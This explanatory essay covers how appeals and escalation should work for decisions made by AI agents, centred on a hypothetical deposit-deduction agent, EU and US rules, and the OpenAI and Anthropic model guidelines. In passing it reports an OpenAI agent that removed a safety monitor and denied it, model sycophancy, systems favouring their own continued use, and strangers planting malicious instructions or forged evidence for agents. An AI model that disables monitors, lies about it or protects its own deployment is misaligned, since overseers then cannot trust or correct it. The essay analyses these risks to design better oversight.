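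Anthropic tested the new models by giving them the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Many other things changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement.

A written principle has little effect if nobody trains or tests models for it. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its sycophantic April 2025 update. The developer also writes the principles, and it has a stake in pleasing its users. Still, outsiders can read and criticise a page of rules far more easily than a hundred thousand ratings.

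One rule for the deposit agent might be that landlords can recover only the remaining value of old paint. If a coat of paint lasts ten years and the hallway's was six years old, the landlord could claim 40 percent of the 420 euros, or 168 euros, regardless of how many landlords would have approved the full amount. The tenants' association and a landlords' association could both comment on the rule before the vendor trained on it. Someone would still have to decide whether the marks were damage or ordinary wear, so the vendor would need the wear judgments too.

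Landlords' ratings would then have a smaller role. If a landlord gives a decision a thumbs-down because the agent missed a broken door, the vendor should treat the rating as a report to check against the photographs, and correct the agent only if the door is broken.

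## Designing an appeal to someone other than the first decider

Better training will reduce the deposit agent's mistakes, but some tenants will still lose money they should have kept. They need a way to *appeal*, which means asking someone else to re-examine the decision. Section 47 of Title 28 of the US Code bars a judge from hearing an appeal in "a case or issue tried by him" (reprinted in Justia's *Disqualification of trial judge to hear appeal*, 2019).

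The Federal Judicial Center's *Recusal* (2002), a guide for judges, describes section 47, which bars judges from hearing appeals of their own decisions, as little noted. It applies mainly when a trial judge is promoted to an appeals court, or sits there temporarily, and is assigned a case they have already decided. Applying it requires only checking the file to see who first decided the case, whereas section 455, the main disqualification statute, requires someone to investigate shareholdings, relatives and the appearance of partiality.

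The rule also applies to individual issues. If the tenant argues that the agent misread a photograph, the reviewer who confirmed the deduction can't hear the appeal. If the tenant argues that the agent treats too many scuffs as damage, the engineer who set the threshold can't hear it, even if the engineer has never seen this hallway.

### Why a colleague is only partly someone else

The vendor could fully comply with Section 47 by passing the complaint to the reviewer at the next desk. This would avoid the problem in *Williams*, where the former prosecutor had an earlier decision to defend. But the second reviewer has the same hourly target, the same manager and the same customer to satisfy as the first. The two may also regularly review each other's decisions, which gives each a reason to be lenient with the other.

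Appeals judges also know the trial judges whose rulings they overturn. But federal judges risk little by reversing a colleague, because they hold office for life and Congress can't cut their pay, protections the vendor's second reviewer doesn't have.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives two examples of what happens when a whole office is under the same pressure. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many approved them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they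 feared scrutiny from above.

Neither example involves a formal appeal, so the evidence is indirect. Still, a Polish job seeker who asked for a second adviser in the same office would have met someone who reported to the same manager as the first.

A vendor that can't afford an outside reviewer for every complaint can make its internal appeals more independent. It can set up a small appeals team with no hourly target, have the team report to someone who doesn't sell to landlords, and remove the first reviewer's name from the file. The team still wouldn't be neutral, because the vendor employs it.

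### What the current rules require

Five existing systems show how much independence lawmakers and companies have been willing to require.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to human intervention in serious, fully automated decisions. When such a decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person affected can also give their side and contest the result. The "controller", the organisation responsible for using the data, provides the intervention, so the reviewer will usually be its employee. The article does not require an outside reviewer. It may change, since White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that member states agreed in October 2026 on their position for talks about amending the GDPR.

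The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* covers EU institutions' own systems. It recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects, that staff have a maximum workload per shift, and that they be able to halt a system without fear of reprisal. It also includes accessible appeals, but none of its items requires the person who hears an appeal to come from outside the institution, and institutions use the checklist to assess themselves.

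The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers. A worker can ask the platform to review a decision that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must give a reasoned written reply within two weeks. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, but the directive does not stop the same person from reviewing it.

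Member states had to write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The four are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and most of them can't yet rely on a national law that fully implements the directive.

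California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that will require businesses, from January 2027, to let people opt out of automated decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A business generally doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer can be an employee of the business, but must understand the system's output, consider what the person submits and have the authority to change the decision.

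Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users of online platforms challenge a decision to remove a post or suspend an account, and many of these decisions are automated. Users can take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator, though the body's decision does not bind the platform. The body must be independent of both platforms and users, including financially, and can't link its staff's pay to the outcome.

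Meta's Oversight Board is a private version of the same idea. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to take their case, and Meta has promised to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law.

| System | Who can ask for a review | Who carries it out | Must the reviewer be independent of the deployer? | Can the reviewer change the decision? |
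|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person whom the decision concerns | The organisation responsible for the decision | No, only competent and authorised | Yes |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The worker, or in some countries a representative | The platform | No, though its oversight staff need competence, training and authority | Yes |
| California's rules | The person whom the decision concerns | A reviewer the business names | No, only competent and authorised | Yes |
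| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | The user, or a person who reported the content | A certified outside body | Yes | No, its decision is not binding |
| Oversight Board | A user who posted or reported the content | A panel of Board members | Yes, through a trust that Meta funds | Yes, for the individual post |

The three reviewers with no duty of independence can all change the decision, while the certified bodies are independent but can only try to persuade the platform. The Board is independent and can change the decision, but it takes very few of the cases users send it.

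An independent reviewer can be of little use without the power to change the decision. In 2020, England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

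### Who may appeal, and how they find out

A tenant can't contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. The Platform Work Directive requires written reasons for the most serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, by the day the decision takes effect. The deposit agent's letter could give reasons by the same deadline and include the photographs, the lease clause, the age of the paint and the address for an appeal.

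A human check before the decision should not cost anyone the right to appeal. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The vendor's reviewer sees every deduction above 300 euros, so the vendor could argue that a tenant who loses 420 euros has had a human decision, while one who loses 250 has not. The tenant with more at stake would then have fewer rights because somebody clicked once. (Whether either sum is serious enough for Article 22 is also doubtful.)

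The EDPS recommends that organisations avoid this problem by treating a system as automated whenever its operators rely heavily on its suggestions. It cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, in which police followed the recommendation in 95 percent of cases. Some of those recommendations were presumably right, so the figure alone doesn't prove that the police stopped using their own judgment. But it is a good reason to allow appeals even when a human was involved in the decision.

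People also need to be able to appeal without fear of retaliation. A courier who depends on an app for next week's shifts may decide a complaint about last week's pay isn't worth the risk. The Platform Work Directive prohibits platforms from punishing workers who complain. If a worker shows facts that suggest a dismissal was retaliation, the platform generally must prove it had another reason. A tenant who needs a reference from the landlord has a similar worry, so the vendor could let the tenants' association file the appeal and handle the correspondence.

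### Who hears it

For small disputes, two stages probably work best. The vendor's appeals team reviews the case first, because it can correct an obvious mistake in minutes. A tenant who is still dissatisfied can then appeal to an outsider whose decision is binding. If the team hasn't replied within two weeks, the case should go to the outsider automatically, so that the vendor can't block an appeal by ignoring it.

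The Platform Work Directive includes a version of the second stage, requiring member states to give workers access to "timely, effective and impartial dispute resolution" when a platform infringes their rights under the directive. This leaves a gap, because a platform can respect those rights by explaining its decision and answering the request for review on time, and still misjudge what the courier did.

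The method of choosing the outsider matters as much on appeal as for a first decision. Under the Digital Services Act, the user chooses among the certified bodies and the platform pays most of the fees. A body that wants more cases therefore has a reason to become known for ruling in favour of users, whereas arbitrators in American brokerage disputes have a reason to avoid annoying the firms. Certification, the ban on outcome-based pay and the platform's freedom to reject a decision all limit this incentive. If the decisions were binding, a regulator should assign the body by rotation instead.

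The trust that funds the Oversight Board protects individual members, since they don't lose a fee for ruling against Meta, but the Board as a whole still needs Meta's money. For a smaller company, a trust makes sense only if the company shares one with others, as landlords could by each paying a charge per flat.

### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may never form an independent opinion. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the radiologists' accuracy, whatever their experience. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Explanations help a tenant decide whether to appeal, but they may mislead the person who hears the appeal.

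The EDPS distinguishes two ways for a second person to check a decision. In a sequential check, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, neither person sees the other's answer. The sequential method makes clear who is accountable for what, while the parallel method keeps one person's answer from influencing the other's.

An appeal can use both methods:

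1. The reviewer sees the photographs, the lease and both sides' evidence, but not the agent's figure or the first reviewer's decision.
2. The reviewer records a provisional figure with a sentence or two of reasons.
3. The software then shows the agent's figure and the reasons for the first decision.
4. The reviewer makes a final decision and explains any change from the provisional figure.

In the deposit case, the tenant's complaint will probably mention 420 euros, so someone would have to remove the figure before the reviewer sees the complaint. The reviewer would still know that the tenant thinks the deduction was too high. Mixing in a few cases in which the landlord appealed, without revealing who brought which, would make that harder to infer.

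The reviewer also needs the complete file, including photographs the agent didn't use. The Platform Work Directive lets courts order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential, but a tenant shouldn't have to go to court to see the photographs. If the vendor doesn't send the file on time, the reviewer could rule for the tenant, as outside reviewers of American health insurance refusals may do in some cases.

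### How freely the reviewer may depart from the first decision

Suppose the reviewer thinks 200 euros would be fair but considers anything from 100 to 450 reasonable. If the reviewer can decide afresh, they would cut the 420-euro deduction to 200, but if they must defer to any reasonable decision, they would leave it unchanged. A vendor that knows reviewers defer can set the agent to choose a figure near the top of the reasonable range every time, and no appeal would correct it.

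Deference makes more sense when the first decider had better evidence than the reviewer. A trial judge watches the witnesses, while an appeals judge normally reads a transcript. The deposit agent had only the photographs and the lease, which the reviewer has too. If someone from the vendor had visited the flat and felt the wall, the reviewer could reasonably trust that person's description of the dent and still decide independently what the tenant should pay.

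The reviewer should not be able to increase the deduction when only the tenant has appealed, or tenants with good cases may be too nervous to appeal. A landlord who thinks 420 euros is too little can file a separate appeal within the same deadline.

A successful appeal should also lead the vendor to look for the same mistake elsewhere. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that prescribe human oversight. Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies can therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposes that agencies should have to justify an algorithm in writing and get public approval before using it.

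Green's article is about human judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a prediction, but part of his criticism also applies to appeals. Suppose a badly chosen scuff threshold affects 40 tenants and four of them appeal. If all four win, the vendor can point to a working appeals process even though the other 36 have not been repaid. The Platform Work Directive addresses future cases by requiring a platform that has infringed a worker's rights to take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. The vendor should also apply the corrected threshold to old photographs and repay wrongly charged tenants who never complained.

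### Whether the decision waits for the appeal

Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) point out in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that many app workers can lose their income overnight when a platform switches off their account. The Platform Work Directive's provisions on review don't suspend the decision while the worker waits. A courier who earns 100 euros a day and works ten days in a fortnight could lose 1,000 euros before the platform has to reply. The platform must pay compensation if the decision infringed the courier's rights and it can't put the decision right, but the money may arrive after the rent is due.

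The directive's two deadlines are also poorly matched. The platform has two weeks from the request to reply, but the directive, read literally, requires it to correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of the decision. If a courier waits ten days before asking for a review, the reply may not be due until ten days after the correction deadline.

Suspending every decision during an appeal would cause other problems. A platform with credible reports that a driver assaulted a passenger can't let the driver keep working for two weeks. It could keep the account closed and pay part of the driver's usual income until the review ends. In a dispute about lateness, it could leave the account open, because a few more late deliveries would do little harm.

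The default during an appeal should depend on which side would suffer more from a wrong decision in the meantime, and on whether anyone could repair the damage afterwards. For deposits, the separate account already solves this problem.

### Who pays for the appeal

The Digital Services Act makes appeals cheap for users. A certified body may charge a user no more than a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

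This suits disputes in which one side handles thousands of cases and the other has one. If the loser had to pay for a 300-euro review, a tenant with a 70 percent chance of recovering 420 euros would, on average, gain 294 euros and pay 90. Many tenants would still hesitate, because they can't spread the risk over 150 cases as the landlord can. If the deduction were only 100 euros, a tenant with the same chance of winning would expect to lose money by appealing. The landlord could then deduct 100 euros from every tenant with little risk of an appeal.

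Free appeals will attract some weak complaints, but the first stage can deal with most of them with little effort. If they become a real burden, a reasonable compromise is to charge a small fee that the tenant gets back after winning. Some American states allow a fee like this for health insurance reviews.

### What reversal rates can tell you

The Oversight Board has overturned Meta's original decision in most of the cases it has decided. The Board chooses a few difficult or important cases from a very large number of appeals, so its record doesn't show how often Meta's decisions are wrong overall. The Platform Work Directive and California's rules are too new to have produced comparable results, and the GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish how often human intervention changes a decision.

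Even complete figures on appeals reveal little about the decisions nobody appealed. Suppose 15 of the year's 150 tenants appeal and nine win. The reversal rate is 60 percent, but the agent's error rate could be anywhere from 6 percent, if every unappealed decision was right, to 96 percent, if all of them were wrong. Medicare's appeal figures have the same limitation on a much larger scale.

A low rate is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that the agent is accurate or that the reviewers approve everything. The vendor should publish how many decisions were made, how many each side appealed, how many appeals succeeded and how long they took. It would also need random re-checks, like those in Gujarat, of the decisions that nobody appealed.

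### People harmed by another user's AI agent

The tenant at least receives a letter about the deduction. Suppose instead that a man asks his AI assistant to do something about a noisy neighbour. The assistant sends the building's manager six complaints, two of them wrongly dated to nights when the neighbour was abroad. The neighbour can argue with the manager, but has no account with the assistant's developer and can't find out what the man told the assistant or stop it sending a seventh.

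Existing rights may not help the neighbour. The GDPR exempts what individuals do for purely personal purposes, and that exemption could well cover the man's use of the assistant. The Platform Work Directive protects workers, and California's rules cover decisions by businesses. The neighbour could sue, but few people would go to court over six emails.

The main argument for giving third parties *standing*, meaning the right to bring an appeal, is that users rarely complain about mistakes that benefit them. Suppose the deposit agent makes 15 deductions that are too high and 15 that are too low. If only the landlord can appeal, and a neutral reviewer corrects 12 of the low ones, 15 errors remain in the landlord's favour and three in the tenants' favour. Neither the agent nor the reviewer was biased, but the final decisions favour the landlord because only the landlord could appeal.

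Wider standing has precedents. The Digital Services Act lets people who reported a post go to outside dispute bodies when the platform leaves it up, and the Oversight Board accepts appeals from users who reported someone else's post. Under the Platform Work Directive, organisations with a legitimate interest in defending workers' rights can take part in proceedings on workers' behalf.

The most obvious objection is that hearing appeals would cost too much. An AI agent that books restaurant tables affects everyone who wanted the same table, and no developer could hear appeals from all of them. The right to appeal could be limited to people the agent named, contacted or took something from. That would exclude the disappointed diners but include the neighbour, as well as a flatmate who paid half of the deposit without signing the lease, since part of the deduction is their money. When many people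 are each harmed slightly, an advocate who can challenge the system's general settings is more practical than thousands of separate appeals.

Delay is a more serious problem for users, who often want an agent because it acts quickly. A third party's appeal therefore shouldn't normally stop the agent. But it should pause an action that nobody can undo, such as selling something the third party claims to own, because a short pause does much less harm than a mistake.

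Some people would also use appeals to harass or obstruct others. A company could challenge every bid that a rival's purchasing agent makes, and the noisy neighbour could contest accurate complaints to wear the man down. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones, after a warning. AI developers could adopt the same rule, but they have a stake in how many complaints count as unfounded, so someone outside the company should confirm each suspension.

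Privacy may be the hardest objection to answer. To show that the assistant made a mistake, the neighbour might want to read the man's conversation with it, which could contain things he would never tell them. The reviewer could read the conversation privately and tell the neighbour only which factual claims the assistant made about them. The neighbour could then produce plane tickets showing they were away on the two nights in question. This gives the neighbour less than a court would, because they can't challenge evidence they never see, but it is much better than having no way to appeal.

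On balance, third parties should have standing to appeal when an agent's action is aimed at an identifiable person. As an inexpensive first step, the developer could have every message the assistant sends to a stranger state that an AI wrote it, identify the developer and give an address where people can complain without an account. The building's manager could forward that address to the neighbour along with the first complaint.

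## Choosing where an AI system sends a decision it should not settle

The neighbour can complain about the assistant's emails only after it has sent them. In *escalation*, the AI system, or a person reviewing its work, passes a case to a different or higher overseer before the decision takes effect. Whoever sets up the system has to choose where these cases go, and a bad choice can make escalation pointless.

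### When the user is the wrong person to ask

The user is often the right person to ask. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user first when the bank details have changed, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The user would lose the money if a fraudster had changed the details, and can phone the supplier to check.

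The deposit agent would get much less from asking its user, the landlord, who would keep the 420 euros in question. On the made-up figures used earlier, the landlord approves 95 of every 100 unjustified deductions, so asking would catch only five.

Sending the decision higher up the same organisation doesn't help much either. The landlord's finance manager has more authority than a clerk, but deductions help the manager's budget too. When an AI system chooses where to send a decision, the recipient's stake therefore matters more than their rank.

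### A routing rule

The deployer can give the system a list of possible recipients and a rule for moving down it:

1. Work out who would bear the cost of a mistake. If only the user would, ask the user. If a third party would, continue.
2. Look up the usual recipient in the table of stakes. Skip anyone who gains from the action the system is about to take.
3. Choose the next person on the list whose stake differs and who has the power to change the decision.
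4. Send that person both sides' evidence and a deadline.
5. If nobody answers in time, apply a default that the deployer chose in advance because it does little damage if it is wrong.

The first step needs no judgment for the deposit agent, because every deduction costs a tenant money. A general assistant has a harder job, because it may not notice that a "shared" account belongs partly to somebody else. The deployer can cover the common cases by listing types of action, such as complaints about a named person or payments from a joint account.

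The second step removes the landlord and the finance manager from the deposit agent's list. The vendor's reviewer comes next, provided the vendor leaves escalated cases out of the hourly count. Larger sums and cases the reviewer can't resolve go to a surveyor. The tenants' association could come between the reviewer and the surveyor, who would then see only the deductions the association objects to.

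The agent can also ask the tenant for facts without giving the tenant a say in the decision. A dated photograph from the day the tenancy began could settle whether the marks were already there, and asking for it takes one email.

The recipient shouldn't automatically get the whole file. Under the new Model Spec, models should respect "contextual integrity", meaning that information suitable for one audience may be wrong for another. In KIberblick's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and an email it drafts to her colleagues must not reveal this. The surveyor needs the photographs, the lease and the dates, but not the tenant's explanation that illness delayed last winter's rent.

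The default needs the most care. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to default to inaction when two of its most fundamental rules conflict. That is sensible for an agent that might delete files, but in the deposit case it leaves all 1,500 euros with the landlord.

The deployer should therefore specify what happens by default if no overseer answers. The agent could split the deposit as before, then return the 420 euros in the separate account to the tenant if no overseer has answered within fourteen days. The landlord could still claim that money afterwards. This default gives the vendor a reason to make its reviewers answer on time, because its own customer loses if they don't. For a claim of 5,000 euros against a tenant who is moving abroad, the same default could be ruinous for the landlord, so the money should stay in the account while the case goes to the surveyor.

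### The cost of waiting and the cost of a mistake

Escalating every case wastes time, and so does escalating to someone who never corrects anything. As a rough guide, escalation is worthwhile when:

Chance the decision is wrong × share of mistakes the recipient corrects × loss from an uncorrected mistake > cost of asking

Suppose the agent estimates a 30 percent chance that the tenant owes nothing. The vendor's reviewer corrects 80 percent of wrong deductions, and the landlord 5 percent. Holding 420 euros for a week costs whoever is owed the money about 7 euros in inconvenience, and six minutes of the reviewer's time costs 3 euros. Asking the reviewer therefore costs 10 euros, and asking the landlord costs 7 if the landlord also takes a week to answer.

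The average loss from a wrong deduction depends on how many tenants recover the money. If every wronged tenant appeals and gets the money back, each loses perhaps 40 euros' worth of time. If only half appeal, the average loss is 230 euros, because the other half lose the full 420. If nobody can recover the money, each tenant loses 420 euros.

| After a wrong deduction | Average loss per mistake | Expected loss at a 30% chance of error | Saved by asking the reviewer | Saved by asking the landlord |
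|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenant appeals and recovers the money | 40 euros | 12 euros | 9.60 euros | 0.60 euros |
| Half of them appeal | 230 euros | 69 euros | 55.20 euros | 3.45 euros |
| Nobody can recover the money | 420 euros | 126 euros | 100.80 euros | 6.30 euros |

Asking the landlord costs more than it saves in every row. Asking the reviewer costs slightly more than it saves when mistakes are easy to reverse, but clearly saves more than it costs in the other two rows. The middle row is probably the most realistic. A tenant who never appeals a deduction loses the money permanently, even if an appeal could have reversed it, so a deployer who counts every appealable decision as reversible will escalate too few cases.

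Reviewers also mistakenly cancel some justified deductions. If this reviewer cancels 5 percent of them, the landlord loses up to 14.70 euros per case on average. Asking the reviewer is still better by about 30 euros in the middle row and 76 euros in the last.

The same formula gives the chance of a wrong deduction above which asking a reviewer is worth 10 euros. Before counting the reviewer's own errors, that threshold is 3 percent when nobody can recover the money and 31 percent when everybody does. A vendor could escalate all 150 of one landlord's yearly decisions, but it couldn't do so for thousands of landlords, and reviewers who see too many cases may stop checking them. The 2025 Model Spec similarly warns that constant requests for confirmation could train users to approve everything.

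These thresholds depend on the agent's estimate of its own chance of error. The vendor has a stake in that estimate, because every escalation takes up its staff's time and may annoy the landlord. An outsider can check the estimate against a random sample of decisions. About 30 of every 100 decisions that the agent gave a 30 percent chance of error should turn out to be wrong.

If the tenant would lose 600 euros without the whole deposit by Friday, a week's delay does more harm than a wrong deduction. The agent should return all the money and let the landlord send a bill.

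### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

A routing rule has to work with the instructions the developer has already trained into the model. The 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions in a *chain of command*, with OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the company building an application, then those from its user. OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

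Third parties have no rank in this chain, but under the Spec, models should still consider them. In the 2025 version, a model should use their likely goals and preferences to help interpret instructions, and should favour actions that cause little disruption to "non-users" and are easy to reverse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm in the new version includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

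The instruction to control side effects used to be a root-level rule, which no user could override. It is now a user-level principle that users can explicitly set aside, which may weaken this protection. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change could matter for the deposit agent if the landlord's instructions include "don't worry about inconveniencing tenants." The vendor should put the routing rule in its own instructions, which outrank the landlord's.

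The October 2026 version also has a new section on human oversight, which says that models should accept correction and shutdown, and should flag signs of misalignment, compromised oversight, or their own disagreement with a decision. "Compromised oversight" could in theory cover a landlord who approves deductions in their own favour, but a deployer shouldn't count on the model to flag this, because the system's design allows it.

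When a model thinks a user is making a mistake, OpenAI wants it to say so and then leave the choice to the user. Its example is someone about to send an angry email they might regret. This approach suits choices that would mainly harm the user. It does little for a tenant when the user is the landlord, because the tenant never hears the warning and is harmed if the landlord ignores it. But a model that overrode its user whenever it predicted harm to someone else would be making contested moral judgments in millions of conversations. Sending such cases to a person with a different stake avoids leaving the decision to either the user or the model.

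Anthropic announced an 84-page constitution for Claude in January 2026. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) describes it as meant to instil "good judgment" and "ethical character" instead of hard-coding a list of rules. Mowshowitz also contrasts its emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference.

Judgment should help when a decision affects someone no rule foresaw, such as the flatmate who paid half of the deposit, but it also makes it harder to predict from a document where the model will send a case. A vendor building on either company's models should test this by running a hundred old cases through the agent and counting how many reach each recipient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Spec.

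### When the developer is the recipient

Like the maker of an AI arbiter, the model's developer has a stake if its own model misread the photographs, even though it can look neutral because it has no interest in the hallway.

The 2025 Model Spec openly acknowledges part of OpenAI's stake. One of its three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. It also lists OpenAI among the stakeholders whose goals should guide how a model interprets its instructions. But the Spec forbids models to pursue revenue for OpenAI. It warns of a "potential conflict of interest" when a user asks whether to buy a paid plan, and in its example, the model tells a user who is short of money that the free plan may be enough.

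That rule covers sales, where the conflict is easy to see. A complaint about the model's own error is harder, because telling the tenant the truth could harm the company's reputation. Honest reporting may protect its reputation in the long run, but the person reading the complaint this week might not see it that way. Anthropic has the same stake in complaints about Claude, regardless of what its constitution asks of the model.

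The developer should still hear about such errors, because only it can fix the model. The agent could send the developer a technical report with the tenant's name removed, and send the decision about the 420 euros to someone else.

### When the user is the suspected wrongdoer

Suppose the deposit agent notices that the landlord has submitted the same photograph of a scratched door for twelve different flats. Asking the landlord for an explanation may only warn them to use better photographs. The vendor wants to keep the landlord as a customer. Should the agent write to the housing authority?

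The case for letting the agent report the landlord is that nobody else may ever discover the fraud, since each tenant sees one photograph and only the agent sees all twelve. A human employee in its position might feel obliged to report the landlord, and many people would admire them for it. An agent that stays silent makes the fraud easier, because the landlord no longer needs a clerk who might object.

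The most practical argument against having the agent report suspected fraud to the authorities is the number of false alarms. Say the vendor's agent handles 100,000 decisions a year, and landlords have faked the evidence in 100 of them. The agent catches 90 of the fakes but also wrongly reports 1 percent of the honest cases, which is 999. Only about 8 percent of its reports would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would make nearly half the reports right, but about 100 honest landlords a year would still have to explain themselves to the authorities. The twelve identical photographs might also have an innocent cause, such as a software error that attached one file to every case.

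A tenant with a grudge could also send the agent a forged email in which the landlord appears to admit everything. The 2025 Model Spec includes examples of strangers hiding malicious instructions in a web page or a pasted article, and anyone who can do that can plant a false confession. The regulator can question a human whistleblower about what they saw, but an agent may be unable to recognize a forgery, and the same forgery could fool a thousand copies of it.

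Confidentiality matters as well. Someone who wants to know whether a past deduction was legal might not ask an assistant that could report them. They would then miss the chance to learn that it was illegal and repay the tenant. The same worry is much more serious for people who use AI to prepare for a meeting with a lawyer or a doctor.

OpenAI's 2025 text tells models not to act as enforcers of laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. But OpenAI runs its own automated monitoring. After human review, the company may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. A vendor should check the current version's wording before relying on the ban.

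Having a person review what the model flags before it goes to the police filters out many false alarms. But OpenAI then decides whether to report its own customers, and a landlord who fakes photographs of doors is very unlikely to meet its threshold for reporting.

A *named independent contact* would fill some of that gap. The vendor's contract would tell every landlord in advance that suspected fabrication goes to a particular person, perhaps at a housing ombudsman's office, whom the landlord neither chose nor pays. The process could run as follows:

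1. The agent stops work on the affected deductions and keeps the disputed money in the separate account.
2. It saves a copy of the evidence that the landlord can't alter.
3. It sends the contact the photographs and file records, without the landlord's other correspondence.
4. The contact asks the landlord for an explanation and decides whether to close the matter, repay the tenants or inform the authorities.

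This differs from whistleblowing because the agent follows an instruction the landlord knew about from the start. The 2025 Spec says a model should never message someone on its own initiative to settle a user's conflict with them, but it lets developers and users agree in advance on what an agent may do and when it must pause. The arrangement seems to fit those limits.

On the figures above, the contact would receive 1,089 cases a year. A first look at six minutes each would take about 109 hours, which is affordable when the cost is spread across thousands of landlords. Most honest landlords would answer one question and hear nothing more. A dishonest landlord could choose a vendor without such a contact, so the arrangement works best if a regulator or trade association requires every vendor to have one.

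If the vendor has no contact in place, the agent should at least refuse to process the suspicious deductions and tell the landlord why. That leaves earlier tenants uncompensated, but the agent stops taking part in the fraud. The vendor should also test what its agent does. It can build a hundred cases with faked photographs and a hundred honest ones, and give the agent an email tool that delivers nothing, so that it can't accuse a real person if it believes a test case. The vendor can then count how often the agent tries to contact the landlord, the named contact or an outsider.

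### Decisions about the AI system's own future

An AI system can face decisions that affect whether people keep using it. In *Should AI Learn When to Recuse Itself?*, Yglesias gives the example of an AI interviewer screening a candidate whose hiring could affect the system's deployment. Under one proposal, the system would automatically lose authority over such a decision, which would go to an independent model or a group of people.

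The proposal doesn't assume that the AI wants to survive. If developers train and select systems partly for continued use, a system may favour its own continued use whether or not it has anything like a motive. Courts likewise disqualify judges without proof of actual bias.

Yglesias finds the idea of recusal appealing but incomplete. Recusal works among people because their conflicts differ. A grant reviewer who recently published with the applicant can hand the application to one who didn't, but another copy of the same AI model would have the same conflict. The rule would also depend on the system noticing and reporting its own conflict. And a system that could choose when to step aside might learn to send decisions to whichever judge would probably favour it.

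One incident gives some support to the objection to self-reporting. OpenAI's 2025 Spec forbids models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown. But Constantin reports that the company said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A single incident can't show how common such behaviour is, but it makes a rule that relies on the agent's own account look unsafe.

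Yglesias would instead define classes of conflict in advance, as the US National Science Foundation does for its grant reviewers, and check for them outside the model. For example, any interview for a job that involves choosing AI vendors would be flagged before it began. The AI could still run the interview and write an assessment, but a second system would evaluate the transcript independently, and a named manager would make the decision and give reasons that the candidate could contest.

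The deployer should keep the list of recipients in separate software that the agent can't edit. This is the better design for ordinary escalation too. The October 2026 Spec tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating, but a locked list works even if a model doesn't follow that instruction.

When the landlord decides whether to renew the deposit agent's contract, the agent can supply the number of deductions, appeals and reversals, but it should have no part in writing the recommendation. Somebody who works for neither the vendor nor its competitors should check those numbers against the bank records. A rival developer's model would be a poor replacement judge if that developer could win the contract.

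## Testing overseers for bias: Medicare's AI-assisted coverage reviews

Comparing an AI agent's figures with the bank records shows where the money went, but not whether a stake influenced an overseer. Medicare's AI-assisted coverage reviews in the United States are a good place to test for that influence, because some of the overseers earn money only when they refuse a request.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. For certain treatments, doctors in these states either ask a technology company for approval in advance or let the company review the bill before Medicare pays. The companies use AI for these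 reviews and receive a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse coverage.

### How a request is reviewed

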